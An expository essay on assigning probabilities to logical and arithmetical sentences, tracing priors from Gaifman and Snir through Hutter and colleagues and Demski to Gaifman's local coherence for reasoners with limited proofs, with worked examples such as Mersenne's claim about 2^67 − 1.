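# Assigning probabilities to logical and arithmetical sentences, from Gaifman to Christiano

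## Sentences as events: the framework of Gaifman and Snir

A prior over sentences assigns each sentence of a formal language a probability before any evidence has come in. A sentence is a formula with no free variables, so it is either true or false once its symbols have an interpretation. Textbooks usually assign probabilities to events, which are sets of possible outcomes, and for most statistical purposes replacing events with sentences only changes the notation. The difference starts to matter when one sentence follows from others but nobody has yet worked out that it does.

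In 1644 Marin Mersenne included 2^67 − 1 in a list of primes of the form 2^n − 1. According to Conrad (2018), in *The Biggest Known Prime Number*, Édouard Lucas proved in 1876 that the number is composite, but without finding a factor. Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, factored it as 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Before Lucas's proof, a well-informed person could reasonably have given the sentence "2^67 − 1 is prime" a middling probability. The usual rules of probability don't allow this. They give every logical truth probability 1, and they require that if B follows from A, B be at least as probable as A. Anyone certain of the axioms of arithmetic must therefore be certain of all their consequences, including that 2^67 − 1 is composite.

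This is the problem of logical omniscience, which *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes as the assumption that an agent already knows all consequences of its beliefs. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the example of a person betting on a remote digit of π, who would have to compute the digit first, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking took up Savage's puzzle and called it entirely general.

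Logicians and computer scientists have since proposed several priors over sentences. These priors differ in which sentences must be certain, whether a program can compute the probabilities, and whether a long run of confirmed instances pushes a general law's probability towards 1.

Rudolf Carnap set up the first programme of this kind in the 1940s, but only for a fragment of a language, with a list of names, finitely many one-place predicates such as "is red", and no way to express "for all" or "there exists". In *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964), the logician Haim Gaifman worked with full first-order languages and arbitrary probabilities. Dana Scott and Peter Krauss extended his work considerably in 1966.

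### A fixed arithmetic and changeable facts

In *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (1982), Gaifman and Snir begin with a language of arithmetic, L0. It has names for the natural numbers, symbols for addition and multiplication, variables that range over the numbers, the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃), and the usual connectives. They then add finitely many "empirical" symbols and call the enlarged language L. An empirical predicate P might express that a given coin toss lands heads, so that P(13) is the sentence "toss 13 lands heads".

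A world, or model, is an interpretation of the empirical symbols. In the coin example, a world is one infinite record of heads and tails. Worlds differ only in this interpretation. The numbers, addition and multiplication are the same in all of them, so 7 + 5 = 12 is true in every world, while P(13) is true in some and false in others. The coin is the simplest case. Suitable empirical predicates can also encode sequences of real numbers or the path of a particle through space.

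A prior Pr is then a function from the sentences of L to non-negative numbers that satisfies four axioms:

1. If φ and ψ are true in exactly the same worlds, Pr(φ) = Pr(ψ).
2. If φ is true in every world, Pr(φ) = 1.
3. If no world makes both φ and ψ true, Pr(φ ∨ ψ) = Pr(φ) + Pr(ψ).
4. Pr(∃v φ(v)) = sup Pr(φ(n₁) ∨ … ∨ φ(nₖ)), where the supremum runs over all finite lists of numbers n₁, …, nₖ.

The first three are the axioms of coherence, and a prior that obeys them is a coherent prior. The fourth is the Gaifman condition, a name that goes back to Scott and Krauss. For universal sentences it comes to

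Pr(∀v φ(v)) = lim Pr(φ(0) ∧ φ(1) ∧ … ∧ φ(n)) as n → ∞.

Without the Gaifman condition, a prior could give probability 1 to "the first n tosses land heads" for every n and still give 0 to "all tosses land heads". It would then give probability 1 to a counterexample, a toss that lands tails at a position beyond every particular number.

Under this condition, the probabilities of quantifier-free sentences determine those of all other sentences. Suppose the coin is fair, so that any k specified outcomes have probability 2^−k. The sentence "all tosses land heads" then has probability 0, the limit of 2^−n as n grows. The sentence "from some toss onwards, all land heads" adds a "there exists" in front of the "for all". For each starting point, the inner sentence again has probability 0. A finite disjunction of these inner sentences is equivalent to the one with the latest starting point, so it also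 has probability 0. The probability of the full sentence is the supremum over such disjunctions, which is therefore 0. With each further layer of quantifiers, the probability is again a limit of values from the layer below. Conversely, Gaifman and Snir prove that if L has no empirical function symbols, any assignment of numbers to the quantifier-free sentences that satisfies the first three axioms extends to exactly one prior on the whole language.

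A purely arithmetical sentence, by contrast, contains no empirical symbol, so it is true in every world or in none, and its probability is 1 or 0. Every prior of this kind gives "2^67 − 1 is prime" probability 0. These priors go beyond logical omniscience because they give probability 1 to every arithmetical truth, and by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent list of axioms for arithmetic that a program can generate leaves some of those truths unprovable. Such a prior does not help someone in Mersenne's position, but Gaifman and Snir were concerned with uncertainty about empirical facts and treated mathematics as settled. Gaifman took up uncertainty about mathematics in 2004, with probabilities for a reasoner who has only limited proofs.

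Certainty about all of arithmetic also makes Pr undefinable in arithmetic. Tarski's theorem states that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of true arithmetical sentences. Pr gives 1 to the true ones and 0 to the false ones, so a formula that defined Pr on all of L would define arithmetical truth. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) presents this as a fairly serious problem for the framework and criticises the decision to give every world the standard natural numbers as its domain. Gaifman and Snir had already noticed the consequence. To get around it, they measured the complexity of a prior by its values on quantifier-free sentences alone, since those determine the rest. That is a good measure, but the difficulty remains, because a program that computes the fair coin's values on quantifier-free sentences does not compute the probability of an arbitrary sentence.

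### Learning from growing evidence

The Gaifman condition is also what makes learning possible, and a short calculation shows how. A general law implies each of its instances, so

Pr(law | first n instances) = Pr(law) / Pr(first n instances).

By the Gaifman condition, the denominator falls towards Pr(law) as n grows, so the ratio tends to 1 if Pr(law) is positive. Suppose a prior gives probability 1/2 each to a fair coin and a coin that always lands heads. After ten heads in a row, "all tosses land heads" has probability 1024/1025. Under the fair-coin prior alone, the probability of this law starts at 0 and stays at 0 after any finite run of heads.

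Gaifman and Snir's Theorem 2.1 extends this to hypotheses of any logical form. An observer tests a sequence of sentences and learns whether each is true. The sequence must separate the worlds, so that for any two different worlds, at least one sentence in it is true in one and false in the other. The sequence "toss 0 lands heads", "toss 1 lands heads" and so on does this. Under this condition, with probability 1, the probability of any hypothesis conditional on the results so far tends to 1 if the hypothesis is true in the observer's world and to 0 if it is false. A true hypothesis that starts with probability 0 stays at 0, but this is consistent with the theorem because the set of worlds in which it is true has probability 0.

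The second half of the theorem concerns two observers with compatible priors, meaning priors that give probability 0 to the same events. If the observers see the same evidence, then with probability 1 the largest difference between their probabilities, over all sentences of the language, shrinks to 0. This can happen even if neither observer's probabilities settle. For example, if the tosses alternate between heads and tails, each observer's probability for heads on the next toss may swing forever between nearly 0 and nearly 1, but the difference between the two observers' probabilities will still shrink to 0. Both halves of the theorem also hold when the observer chooses each test based on earlier results, as in random sampling.

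The framework allows learning from evidence about empirical laws with positive prior probability, but not about arithmetical laws. "Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" has probability 0 or 1 from the start, so checking a billion cases does not change that probability.

Gaifman and Snir attach two caveats to the theorem. First, "with probability 1" means probability 1 under the observer's own prior, so the result is an "inner justification" and gives no reason to prefer one prior over another. Second, one cannot estimate how long "the long run" is without further assumptions.

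Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, turns the first caveat into an objection. Suppose an agent sees an infinite binary sequence bit by bit and tries to determine whether it encodes a rational number. For any Bayesian agent, there is a rich infinite family of sequences that would prevent convergence to the truth. Agents who are open-minded in a certain appealing sense fail on typical sequences, meaning all sequences outside a set that is negligibly small in the topological sense. Yet all these agents give probability 0 to their own failure. Belot concludes that the Bayesian account of rationality requires a kind of arrogance. *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022) replies that the worry largely goes away if convergence concerns an arbitrarily large but finite number of observations. That seems the right way to read the theorem for any actual observer,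 but it makes the second caveat more pressing, since a finite observer needs to know how many observations are enough.

A related suspicion is that a Bayesian might arbitrarily put the worlds where convergence fails into the set of probability 0. Gaifman and Snir showed that, for a definable prior and a suitably simple way of testing, the worlds in which the probability of every hypothesis converges to its truth value are exactly the "random" ones, meaning those that satisfy every sentence of probability 1. *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (2024) proves sharper results for computable priors. Convergence succeeds on standard classes of algorithmically random points, and concepts from the theory of computation describe its rates. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) similarly characterises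 a form of agreement between sufficiently close computable priors. The exceptions are therefore not arbitrary, but they are still exceptions by the standard of the prior in question, which is the standard Belot complained about.

### What it costs to keep an open mind

What the theorem guarantees depends on which hypotheses have positive prior probability. Gaifman and Snir call a prior dogmatic about a sentence if it gives the sentence probability 0 even though the sentence is true in some world. A prior is non-dogmatic for a stated class of sentences if it gives positive probability to every sentence in the class that is true in some world. Ideally, a prior would be non-dogmatic about every sentence and also possible to write down, and their theorems show how far these two aims conflict.

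Stating them requires the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks formulas by how many times "for all" and "there exists" alternate. The bottom level contains formulas whose quantifiers all have bounds, such as "for all v below 1000". "2^67 − 1 is prime" belongs here, since there are only finitely many candidate factors. A Σ₁ formula puts "there exists" in front of a bottom-level formula, and a Π₁ formula puts "for all" in front, as in the claim that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes. "There are infinitely many Mersenne primes" is Π₂ because it means that for every n there exists a larger p such that 2^p − 1 is prime. The levels continue in this way, and a condition is Δₙ if it has both a Σₙ form and a Πₙ form.

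Priors can be classified on the same scale. A prior is definable if some formula of L0 gives its values on quantifier-free sentences to any desired accuracy, and it is Δₙ if a Δₙ formula suffices. The Δ₁ priors, such as the fair coin, are the computable ones. The Δ₂ priors are computable in the limit, meaning that a program's successive guesses approach the right value, but it is never possible to tell from the output how close they are.

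Quantifiers make probabilities harder to compute. If a prior is Δₙ, its values on Σₘ sentences are Δₘ₊ₙ, and when m ≥ 1, no prior has values on these sentences below Δₘ₊₁. So even for the fair coin, the probabilities of sentences with a single unbounded quantifier are in general computable only in the limit. A program can directly compute the probability of "2^67 − 1 is prime", but doing so amounts to testing whether the number is prime.

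Every definable prior excludes the hypothesis T, "P is a truth predicate for arithmetic". P is a predicate of numbers, and it can serve as a predicate of sentences because logicians assign a code number to each sentence of arithmetic. T lists the conditions that a truth predicate must meet: P holds of the code of a negation exactly when it fails for the code of the negated sentence, it holds of the code of a universal sentence exactly when it holds of the codes of all its instances, and so on. T is a Π₂ sentence, and it is true in any world where P holds of precisely the codes of the true sentences.

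By Theorem 3.7, every definable prior gives T probability 0. Suppose a definable prior Pr gave T positive probability, and let ψ be any arithmetical sentence, with code c. If ψ is true, P(c) holds in every world where T holds, so T ∧ P(c) has the same positive probability as T. If ψ is false, no world satisfies both T and P(c), so the conjunction has probability 0. Hence ψ is true exactly when Pr(T ∧ P(c)) > 0. Since Pr is definable and these conjunctions all have the same low complexity, a formula of arithmetic can express that condition. The formula would define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which contradicts Tarski's theorem.

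The exclusion is narrow. Let c be the code of "2^67 − 1 is prime". The arithmetical sentence has probability 0, but P(c) is an empirical sentence, and a prior may well give it probability 1/2. However, a definable prior must give probability 0 to T, the hypothesis that P matches arithmetical truth everywhere. An observer in a world where T holds could confirm the match case by case forever without raising the probability of T above 0.

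**A law built to defeat a given prior.** T is a rather exotic hypothesis, but Theorem 3.8 gives much plainer ones by a diagonal construction. Gaifman and Snir credit the idea to Hilary Putnam. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg (2018) writes that Putnam took Carnap's programme to aim at a universal learning machine and used a diagonal proof to argue that no such machine is possible.

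Given a definable prior, we can build a sequence of heads and tails one toss at a time. At each step, we approximate the probability that the prior gives to heads on the next toss, given the sequence so far. We write heads if the result is below about one half, and tails otherwise. The prior therefore gives each outcome, conditional on the earlier ones, a probability of at most 1/2 + 1/k, where k is any whole number chosen in advance. The margin 1/k is needed because the approximations may never settle on which side of one half a value lies. With k = 100, the first ten tosses match the sequence with probability at most 0.51^10, or about 0.0012. This bound shrinks to 0 as the number of tosses grows, so by the Gaifman condition the prior gives probability 0 to the law that the coin follows this sequence forever.

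If the prior is computable, so is the law, and a short program could predict every toss. Yet after a million correct predictions, the prior would still assign a probability of no more than 0.51 to the next one being correct. This is a worse failure than assigning probability 0 to the law as a whole, because even a long run of successes does not make the prior assign a high probability to the next instance.

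For any Δₙ prior, Gaifman and Snir construct a second Δₙ prior that gives probability 1 to a law the original excludes. The average of the two is also Δₙ and is strictly less dogmatic than the original. The same construction applies to the average, so no level contains a least dogmatic prior.

Theorem 3.14 shows that the next level up does contain a prior that is open to everything below. For each n there is a Δₙ₊₁ prior that gives positive probability to every event to which at least one Δₙ prior does. The proof lists all the Δₙ priors as Pr₀, Pr₁, Pr₂, … and takes the weighted sum

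½ Pr₀ + ¼ Pr₁ + ⅛ Pr₂ + …

If the sum gives an event probability 0, so does every prior on the list. The sum is one level higher than the priors on the list because no Δₙ procedure can produce the list. If one could, the sum would itself be a Δₙ prior and would exclude a law that some other Δₙ prior allows, which is impossible. For n = 1, the sum is a prior that is computable in the limit and allows everything that any computable prior allows. Gaifman and Snir also find a Δ₂ prior that is non-dogmatic about all Π₁ sentences, provided the language has no empirical function symbols. By the diagonal argument, no computable prior can be non-dogmatic about all of these sentences.

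The conflict disappears if the prior need not be definable. There are only countably many sentences, so for each sentence that could be true, one can choose a world that makes it true, and then give the chosen worlds the weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. The resulting prior satisfies all four axioms and is not dogmatic about any sentence, but by Theorem 3.7 no formula of arithmetic defines it. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Marcus Hutter and colleagues prove a similar existence theorem for a more expressive logic.

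Gaifman and Snir expected the more interesting trade-offs to lie among the computable priors, where the arithmetical hierarchy is too coarse to show them. For example, they left open whether there is a primitive recursive prior that gives positive probability to every law of the form "F(v) = g(v) for all v", where F is an empirical function symbol and g is primitive recursive. The primitive recursive functions are, roughly, those that a program can compute using only loops whose number of iterations is fixed before they start.

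## Coherent priors over every sentence: Hutter and colleagues, and Demski

Gaifman and Snir's priors give probability 1 to every arithmetical truth because all their worlds share the standard natural numbers. Two proposals from 2012 drop this restriction. They let a world interpret every non-logical symbol in any way, including "+" and "×", so the only sentences that must have probability 1 under a coherent prior are the valid ones, those true under every interpretation. The axioms of arithmetic get no special treatment, and conditioning on them gives them probability 1.

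A convenient set of axioms is Robinson arithmetic, a finite list of basic facts about 0, "the next number", addition and multiplication. Let Q be the conjunction of these axioms. Q proves the result of any calculation with particular numbers. Before conditioning on Q, "2^67 − 1 is prime" can have a probability strictly between 0 and 1, since logic alone doesn't fix what "×" means. Conditional on Q, it has probability 0, because Q proves that the number is composite. These priors are therefore still logically omniscient once conditioned on Q, and can't represent the uncertainty of someone who, like Mersenne, doesn't know the number's factors.

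The difference lies in the sentences that Q leaves undecided. Gödel's incompleteness theorem gives a sentence G of the form "no number has property F", where a calculation can settle whether any particular number has F. G is true, and Q proves that each particular number lacks F, but Q proves neither G nor its negation. Some worlds therefore satisfy Q and G, others satisfy Q and not-G, and a coherent prior can give G a probability strictly between 0 and 1 conditional on Q. In the worlds that satisfy Q and not-G, anything that has F is an extra element, distinct from 0, 1, 2 and so on, which logicians call a non-standard number.

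### Worlds in which every exception has a name

Marcus Hutter, John Lloyd, Kee Siong Ng and William Uther set out the first proposal in their 2013 journal article *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*. They use higher-order logic, whose quantifiers can range over functions and predicates as well as individuals.

Their central notion is the separating world (or separating model). A closed term is an expression without free variables that names something, such as "0" or "3 + 5". A world is separating if, whenever two closed terms stand for different functions, some closed term names an argument on which those functions differ. A predicate counts as a function whose values are "true" and "false", so if a predicate fails for something in a separating world, it also fails for something that has a name. In a language with a single name, a, and a predicate p, the sentence "a has p,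 but something lacks p" is true in many worlds. None of them is separating, because whatever lacks p has no name.

Hutter and colleagues then define two degrees of open-mindedness, both named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who held that an event singled out in advance will not happen if its probability is zero. A prior is strongly Cournot if it gives positive probability to every sentence that is true in some world, and Cournot if it does so for every sentence that is true in some separating world. The strong version can conflict with the Gaifman condition. In the one-name language, "a has p, but something lacks p" is true in some world, but the Gaifman condition gives it probability 0 by making it exactly as probable as the contradiction "a has p, but a lacks p".

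The weaker version is the right one for learning. Theorem 27 shows that a prior over a countable language confirms every universal hypothesis that has a separating model if and only if the prior is both Gaifman and Cournot. A prior confirms a hypothesis if the hypothesis's probability tends to 1 when conditioned on more and more of its named instances.

The two conditions suffice by the same argument as in the 1982 framework, using the ratio Pr(law) / Pr(first n instances). Conversely, any sentence ψ is equivalent to the universal sentence "for all x, ψ and x = x", and a prior can confirm a hypothesis only if it gives it positive probability at the start. A prior that confirms all the hypotheses in question must therefore be Cournot. It also satisfies the Gaifman condition for each of them, since otherwise the ratio could not tend to 1. The remaining case is a universal sentence "all x are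 φ" that has no separating model. Some separating world then has a named counterexample t. The weaker hypothesis "every x is φ, or t is not φ" is true in that world, so the prior confirms it. Subtracting the probability of "t is not φ" from both sides gives the Gaifman condition for the original sentence.

Three simple priors show why both conditions matter. For each, the names are 0, 1, 2 and so on, the hypothesis is "all x are B", and the evidence is that the things with the first n names are B.

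| Prior | "All x are B" at n = 0 | At n = 1 | At n = 10 | Next instance, after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coins | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Half "all B", half a world whose only exception has no name | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Half "all B", half fair coins | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.999 | 0.9995 |

The fair-coin prior satisfies the Gaifman condition but gives probability 0 to the hypothesis that all ravens are black. An agent with this prior remains certain that a non-black raven exists, however many black ravens it sees. Hutter and colleagues note that splitting probability evenly over all sentences without quantifiers has much the same result. They conclude that one has to include quantified sentences when constructing a prior, even if the goal is only to predict the next raven's color.

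Under the second prior, the agent starts out completely undecided about the hypothesis, but the prior violates the Gaifman condition. Its second world contains the ordinary numbers and a further chain of non-standard ones, and B fails for just one non-standard number. B holds for every named instance in both worlds, so no instance can favour one world over the other. The agent is therefore certain that B will hold in each next case but always remains undecided about the hypothesis.

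The third prior is the earlier mixture of a fair coin and one that always lands heads. It gives the hypothesis a probability of 1/(1 + 2^−n).

The middle case depends on which things have names in the language. Many logics have a description operator, which turns a predicate into a name for "the thing that has it". With this operator, "the thing that is not B" would name the exception, and the list 0, 1, 2, … would no longer cover everything with a name. Hutter and colleagues leave the operator out so that checking the ordinary numbers is enough, in the limit, to confirm a universal law about them.

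### A prior that exists but has no definition

Theorem 40 states that every countable language has a prior that is both Gaifman and Cournot. The proof builds the prior by weighting a list of worlds, as in the undefinable prior of the 1982 framework, but uses only separating worlds. It lists the sentences that have separating models as χ₁, χ₂, χ₃ and so on. For each i, it picks a separating world in which χᵢ is true and gives that world mass 1/(i(i+1)). The masses add up to 1 because each equals 1/i − 1/(i+1). Every χᵢ has positive probability, so the prior is Cournot. The prior is also Gaifman because a universal sentence fails in a separating world only if a named instance fails there.

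This does not contradict Gaifman and Snir's Theorem 3.7, which concerns only definable priors. The prior exists by Theorem 40, but it need not be definable by a formula of arithmetic.

No arithmetical formula can define even the list χ₁, χ₂, … used in the first step of the proof. Suppose every closed term for a number in the language is provably equal to one of 0, 1, 2, …. In a separating world where Q holds, whenever "there exists a number such that …" is true, one of 0, 1, 2, … is an example. Arithmetical sentences therefore have the same truth values there as in the standard numbers, so an arithmetical sentence ψ is true exactly when "Q and ψ" has a separating model. A formula that defined the list would then define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

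By the same argument, much of what was gained by dropping the standard numbers is lost. If a prior satisfies the Gaifman condition with 0, 1, 2, … as the instances, then conditional on Q it gives every arithmetical sentence probability 1 or 0, and it gives G probability 1. A prior that leaves G open has to put some weight on worlds with non-standard numbers. It then treats G the way the second prior in the table treats "all x are B", in that each instance is certain but the law never becomes certain. A prior therefore cannot both leave undecided arithmetical sentences open and allow every universal law to be learned from its numbered instances.

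Hutter and colleagues also ask how someone with probabilities for only a few sentences should extend them to all the others. A set of n sentences divides the worlds into at most 2^n cells, according to which of the sentences are true. Among all the priors that agree with the given probabilities, they choose the one closest to a starting prior ξ, where the distance is the relative entropy

KL(μ‖ξ) = Σ μ(cell) log (μ(cell) / ξ(cell)),

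taken to the limit as further sentences divide the cells more finely. The minimum multiplies ξ by a constant inside each cell. For example, if ξ gives A probability 0.2 and the person believes A with probability 0.5, the mass of every A-world grows by a factor of 2.5 and that of every other world shrinks by a factor of 0.625. Any further sentence C then has probability ½ ξ(C | A) + ½ ξ(C | not-A). If the person is certain of all the given sentences, the method reduces to ordinary conditioning.

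Some sets of beliefs have no coherent extension. For example, probabilities of 0.6 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.1 for "A and B" would give "A or B" a probability of 1.1. Checking whether an extension exists requires knowing which cells contain a world, and no algorithm can decide this in general. The paper describes a reasoning agent built on these ideas, but calls it fictitious because many of its operations are incomputable, and leaves approximations as an open problem.

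### Demski's random theories

Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, proposed a prior that a program can approximate. It is defined by a random process that builds a theory in first-order logic, one sentence at a time. A simple grammar generates each candidate sentence by choosing every connective, quantifier and symbol with a fixed probability, so shorter candidates tend to be more likely. A candidate joins the theory unless it contradicts the sentences already there. The process continues forever, and the prior probability of a sentence is the probability that it ever joins the theory.

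The resulting prior is coherent. At every stage, at least one of A and not-A is consistent with the theory so far, and the grammar keeps producing both. Eventually one of them is added, which rules out the other. If A is in the theory and implies B, then not-B can never be added, so B eventually is. With probability 1, then, the finished theory contains exactly one of each sentence and its negation, along with all its own consequences. It completely describes a world, and the probability of a sentence is the chance that a theory generated this way contains it. A valid sentence is always consistent with the theory, so it has probability 1. Any consistent sentence might be drawn first, so every consistent sentence has positive probability. Hutter and colleagues call such a prior strongly Cournot.

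For example, suppose the only candidates are a, not-a, b, not-b and "a and b", each is equally likely at every draw, and a sentence counts as true if the finished theory implies it.

- If a comes first, the sentences that can still settle b are b, not-b and "a and b". Two of the three make b true, so both letters end up true with probability 2/3.
- If b comes first, the same holds by symmetry.
- If not-a comes first, "a and b" is no longer possible, and b is true with probability 1/2. The case of not-b is the mirror image.
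- If "a and b" comes first, both are true.

Averaging over the five first draws gives P(a and b) = 1/5 × (2/3 + 2/3 + 1) = 7/15. Exactly one letter is true with probability 1/3, divided equally between a and b, so P(a) = P(b) = 7/15 + 1/6 = 19/30. Neither is true with probability 1/5, so P(a or b) = 4/5. These values are consistent, since P(a) + P(b) − P(a and b) = 19/30 + 19/30 − 7/15 = 4/5.

Logic gives no reason to favour a over not-a. The probability of a exceeds one half only because the list includes "a and b" but no matching sentence that implies not-a. The prior therefore depends on the grammar, and writing the same sentences differently would change its values. The toy case also shows that conditioning on a differs from starting the theory with a. The conditional probability of b given a is (7/15)/(19/30) = 14/19, or about 0.74, while b is true with probability 2/3 in a theory that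 starts with a. The conditional probability is higher because it also covers the theories in which a was added as part of "a and b".

**The sampling program.** No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary set of sentences is consistent, so the process itself cannot be run. Demski's program instead runs an imperfect version repeatedly. To estimate the probability of A, it starts with an empty theory, draws sentences from the grammar, and searches for a contradiction for a time t after each draw. If it finds one, it removes the latest sentence. Once A or not-A has joined the theory, the program counts a positive or negative sample respectively, increases t, and restarts with an empty theory. By Theorem 2, the share of positive samples approaches the prior probability of A. Any given contradiction can be found in a finite time, so as t rises, inconsistent samples become rarer and consistent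 ones dominate the counts.

The approximation behaves more like a person than the prior does. Suppose we run the program on "Q, and 2^67 − 1 is prime" and on Q alone, and divide the first estimate by the second. Until the search is long enough to find a proof that the number is composite, some samples will contain both Q and the false sentence, and the ratio will stay above 0. Once the search reliably finds the proof, new samples will no longer contain both, and the ratio will fall towards 0 as the old samples lose weight. Demski cites Mersenne's mistake, which he takes from Gaifman's 2004 paper, as an example of what a theory of realistic reasoning has to allow for. He does not claim a complete solution. The program gives no bound on its error at any stage, and its intermediate estimates depend on the order in which it searches for proofs.

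**Learning.** Demski acknowledges that observing more instances of a generalisation need not push its probability to 1. He expects the approximations to raise it, but adds that this can't be made precise without further assumptions about the approximation process. The sentence G shows that the prior itself can fail to learn a generalisation. Conditional on Q, every instance of G already has probability 1, so observing the instances changes nothing. Since "Q and not-G" is consistent, it has positive probability, and so G's probability stays below 1. Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, reports a separate weakness with statistical patterns, which Paul Christiano was the first to point out.

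**Relation to algorithmic priors.** Demski modelled his prior on the universal distribution of algorithmic information theory, which feeds random bits to a universal computer and treats the output as a prediction of a bit sequence. This distribution is poorly suited to predicting the truth values of a numbered list of sentences because it ignores the logical relations between the bits, so even after we accept A, it leaves some probability for not-A. Its programs also print their bits in order, whereas a search for proofs finds the consequences of a theory in no particular order. Demski therefore considers programs that can print a bit for any position and drops those that contradict themselves. He suggests that his prior, applied to bit sequences, is equivalent to the resulting distribution in the sense that reaching a given conclusion from either one takes at most a constant multiple of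 the evidence required from the other. He only sketches the argument and labels the claim a conjecture.

### Why no program can do better than approximate

A program can compute the values of a coherent prior to any desired accuracy only if the prior gives the arithmetic theory Q probability 0. One such prior, over a finite vocabulary, puts all its weight on a single world containing one object.

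Suppose instead that a computable coherent prior Pr gives Q positive probability. List all the sentences of arithmetic as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … and build a theory as follows. Start with Q. At each step, let T be the conjunction of everything chosen so far, with Pr(T) > 0, and consider the next sentence φ. By coherence,

Pr(T) = Pr(T and φ) + Pr(T and not-φ),

so at least one of the two terms on the right is positive. Compute both to higher and higher accuracy until one of them is certainly above 0, and add the corresponding sentence, φ or not-φ, to the theory. The wait at each step is finite, so a program can carry out the whole construction.

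The resulting theory contains Q and decides every sentence of arithmetic. It is consistent because each finite part of it has positive probability and a contradiction has probability 0. But Gödel and Rosser proved that no computable theory containing Q is both consistent and complete, so no such prior exists. Demski's prior, which is computable in the limit, is as close to computable as a coherent prior that allows for arithmetic can be.

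His prior's trouble with generalisations is also unavoidable, and changing its grammar would not help. If a prior is computable in the limit, some formula of arithmetic defines its values on all sentences. If it also gave Q positive probability and satisfied the Gaifman condition over 0, 1, 2, …, it would match arithmetical truth conditional on Q, which would again contradict Tarski's theorem. So any coherent prior that a program can approximate and that gives Q positive probability must fail to learn at least one law from its numbered instances.

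A reasoner that must compute its probabilities by a given time has to give up some coherence. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) treat each sentence as a stock that pays a dollar if the sentence is true, and obtain computable prices that become coherent only in the limit. Gaifman (2004) had instead required coherence only over a limited set of sentences.

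## Gaifman's probabilities for a reasoner with limited proofs

None of the priors discussed so far can represent someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic but is uncertain whether 2^67 − 1 is prime. Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) allows this uncertainty by requiring coherence only within a limited set of sentences. The reasoner assigns probabilities only to sentences in this set, and has to respect only the proofs that use no sentences outside it.

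### Is limited deduction a fault?

One could keep the usual theory as an ideal that real people fall short of. The philosopher Isaac Levi defends a view of this kind in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?* (1999). He separates what people are committed to believing from what they manage to believe. Suppose Jones is sure that Bill is Joe's father, and then learns that Joe is married to Sue. Jones is then committed to believing that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, whether or not he has worked it out. Working it out improves his performance but doesn't change his commitments. Levi grants that bad memory, limited computing power and emotional strain keep everyone from fulfilling all their commitments, but he thinks a rational agent has a duty to take steps to do better.

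On this view, if Mersenne accepted ordinary arithmetic, he was already committed in 1644 to 2^67 − 1 being composite. This is consistent, but it gives him no probability to bet with. Levi requires probabilities to be coherent relative to the agent's full beliefs and everything that follows from them, so the false sentence "2^67 − 1 is prime" has probability 0 however hard it is to refute. Olsson (2006) points out in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi* that the theory describes moves from one fully worked-out state to another and leaves how anyone reaches such a state to a separate study.

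Gaifman denies that limited deductive capacity is a shortfall. He regards it as part of what reasoning is. To reason is to get from some sentences to others by steps that take effort, and a mind that saw every consequence at once would never need to do it. Levi's ideal does explain why we criticise people who miss an easy inference, but the criticism has force only when the person could feasibly have made the inference. Settling whether 2^400 − 593 is prime by trial division could take around 10^60 divisions, and nobody can have a duty to do that many before placing a bet.

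Uncertainty about a calculation can be much like uncertainty about a fact. Suppose someone wants to know whether the total number of stones in two collections is divisible by 7. Before counting, they can reasonably assign this a probability of about 1/7. They then count each collection separately and write down two long numbers, but don't add them. They could get the same answer by adding the numbers on paper or by pushing the collections together and counting again. Yet the usual theory forbids the 1/7 as soon as both counts are known. Garber makes a similar complaint in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), arguing that it should be no more irrational not to know the least prime above a million than not to know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

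### Proofs that stay inside a set

The obvious way to limit a reasoner is by the length of proofs, so that it need respect only proofs of, say, 100 lines or fewer. This does not work. Coherence requires that if α implies β, then Pr(α) ≤ Pr(β). Suppose β has a 60-line proof from α, and γ has a 60-line proof from β, but every proof of γ from α takes more than 100 lines. The two short proofs give

Pr(α) ≤ Pr(β) and Pr(β) ≤ Pr(γ), hence Pr(α) ≤ Pr(γ).

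The reasoner must therefore respect an implication even when its proof is over the limit. The chain can have any number of links, and we can cut any long proof into short pieces, each of which derives, from the conjunction of the lines so far, the same conjunction with a few more lines added. The limit therefore excludes no proof.

A proof's length is a poor measure of how hard it is to find. Cole's factorisation refutes "2^67 − 1 is prime" with a single multiplication, but no one found the factors until more than two centuries after Mersenne claimed the number was prime.

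Gaifman instead restricts the sentences to a finite set S. A local proof is a proof whose lines all belong to S. If one local proof leads from α to β and another from β to γ, writing the second after the first gives a local proof of γ from α. So every inequality that follows by chaining others also corresponds to a local proof. Proofs need no separate length limit, because a proof never needs to repeat a line and so never needs more lines than S has sentences.

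Gaifman's conditions (I) to (IV) amount to the ordinary laws of probability with local proofs in place of proofs. Between them they require the following, wherever S contains the sentences in question:

- Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and a sentence with a local proof has probability 1.
- The probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1.
- If there is a local proof of β from α, then Pr(α) ≤ Pr(β).
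- If a local proof shows that α and β exclude each other, then Pr(α ∨ β) = Pr(α) + Pr(β).

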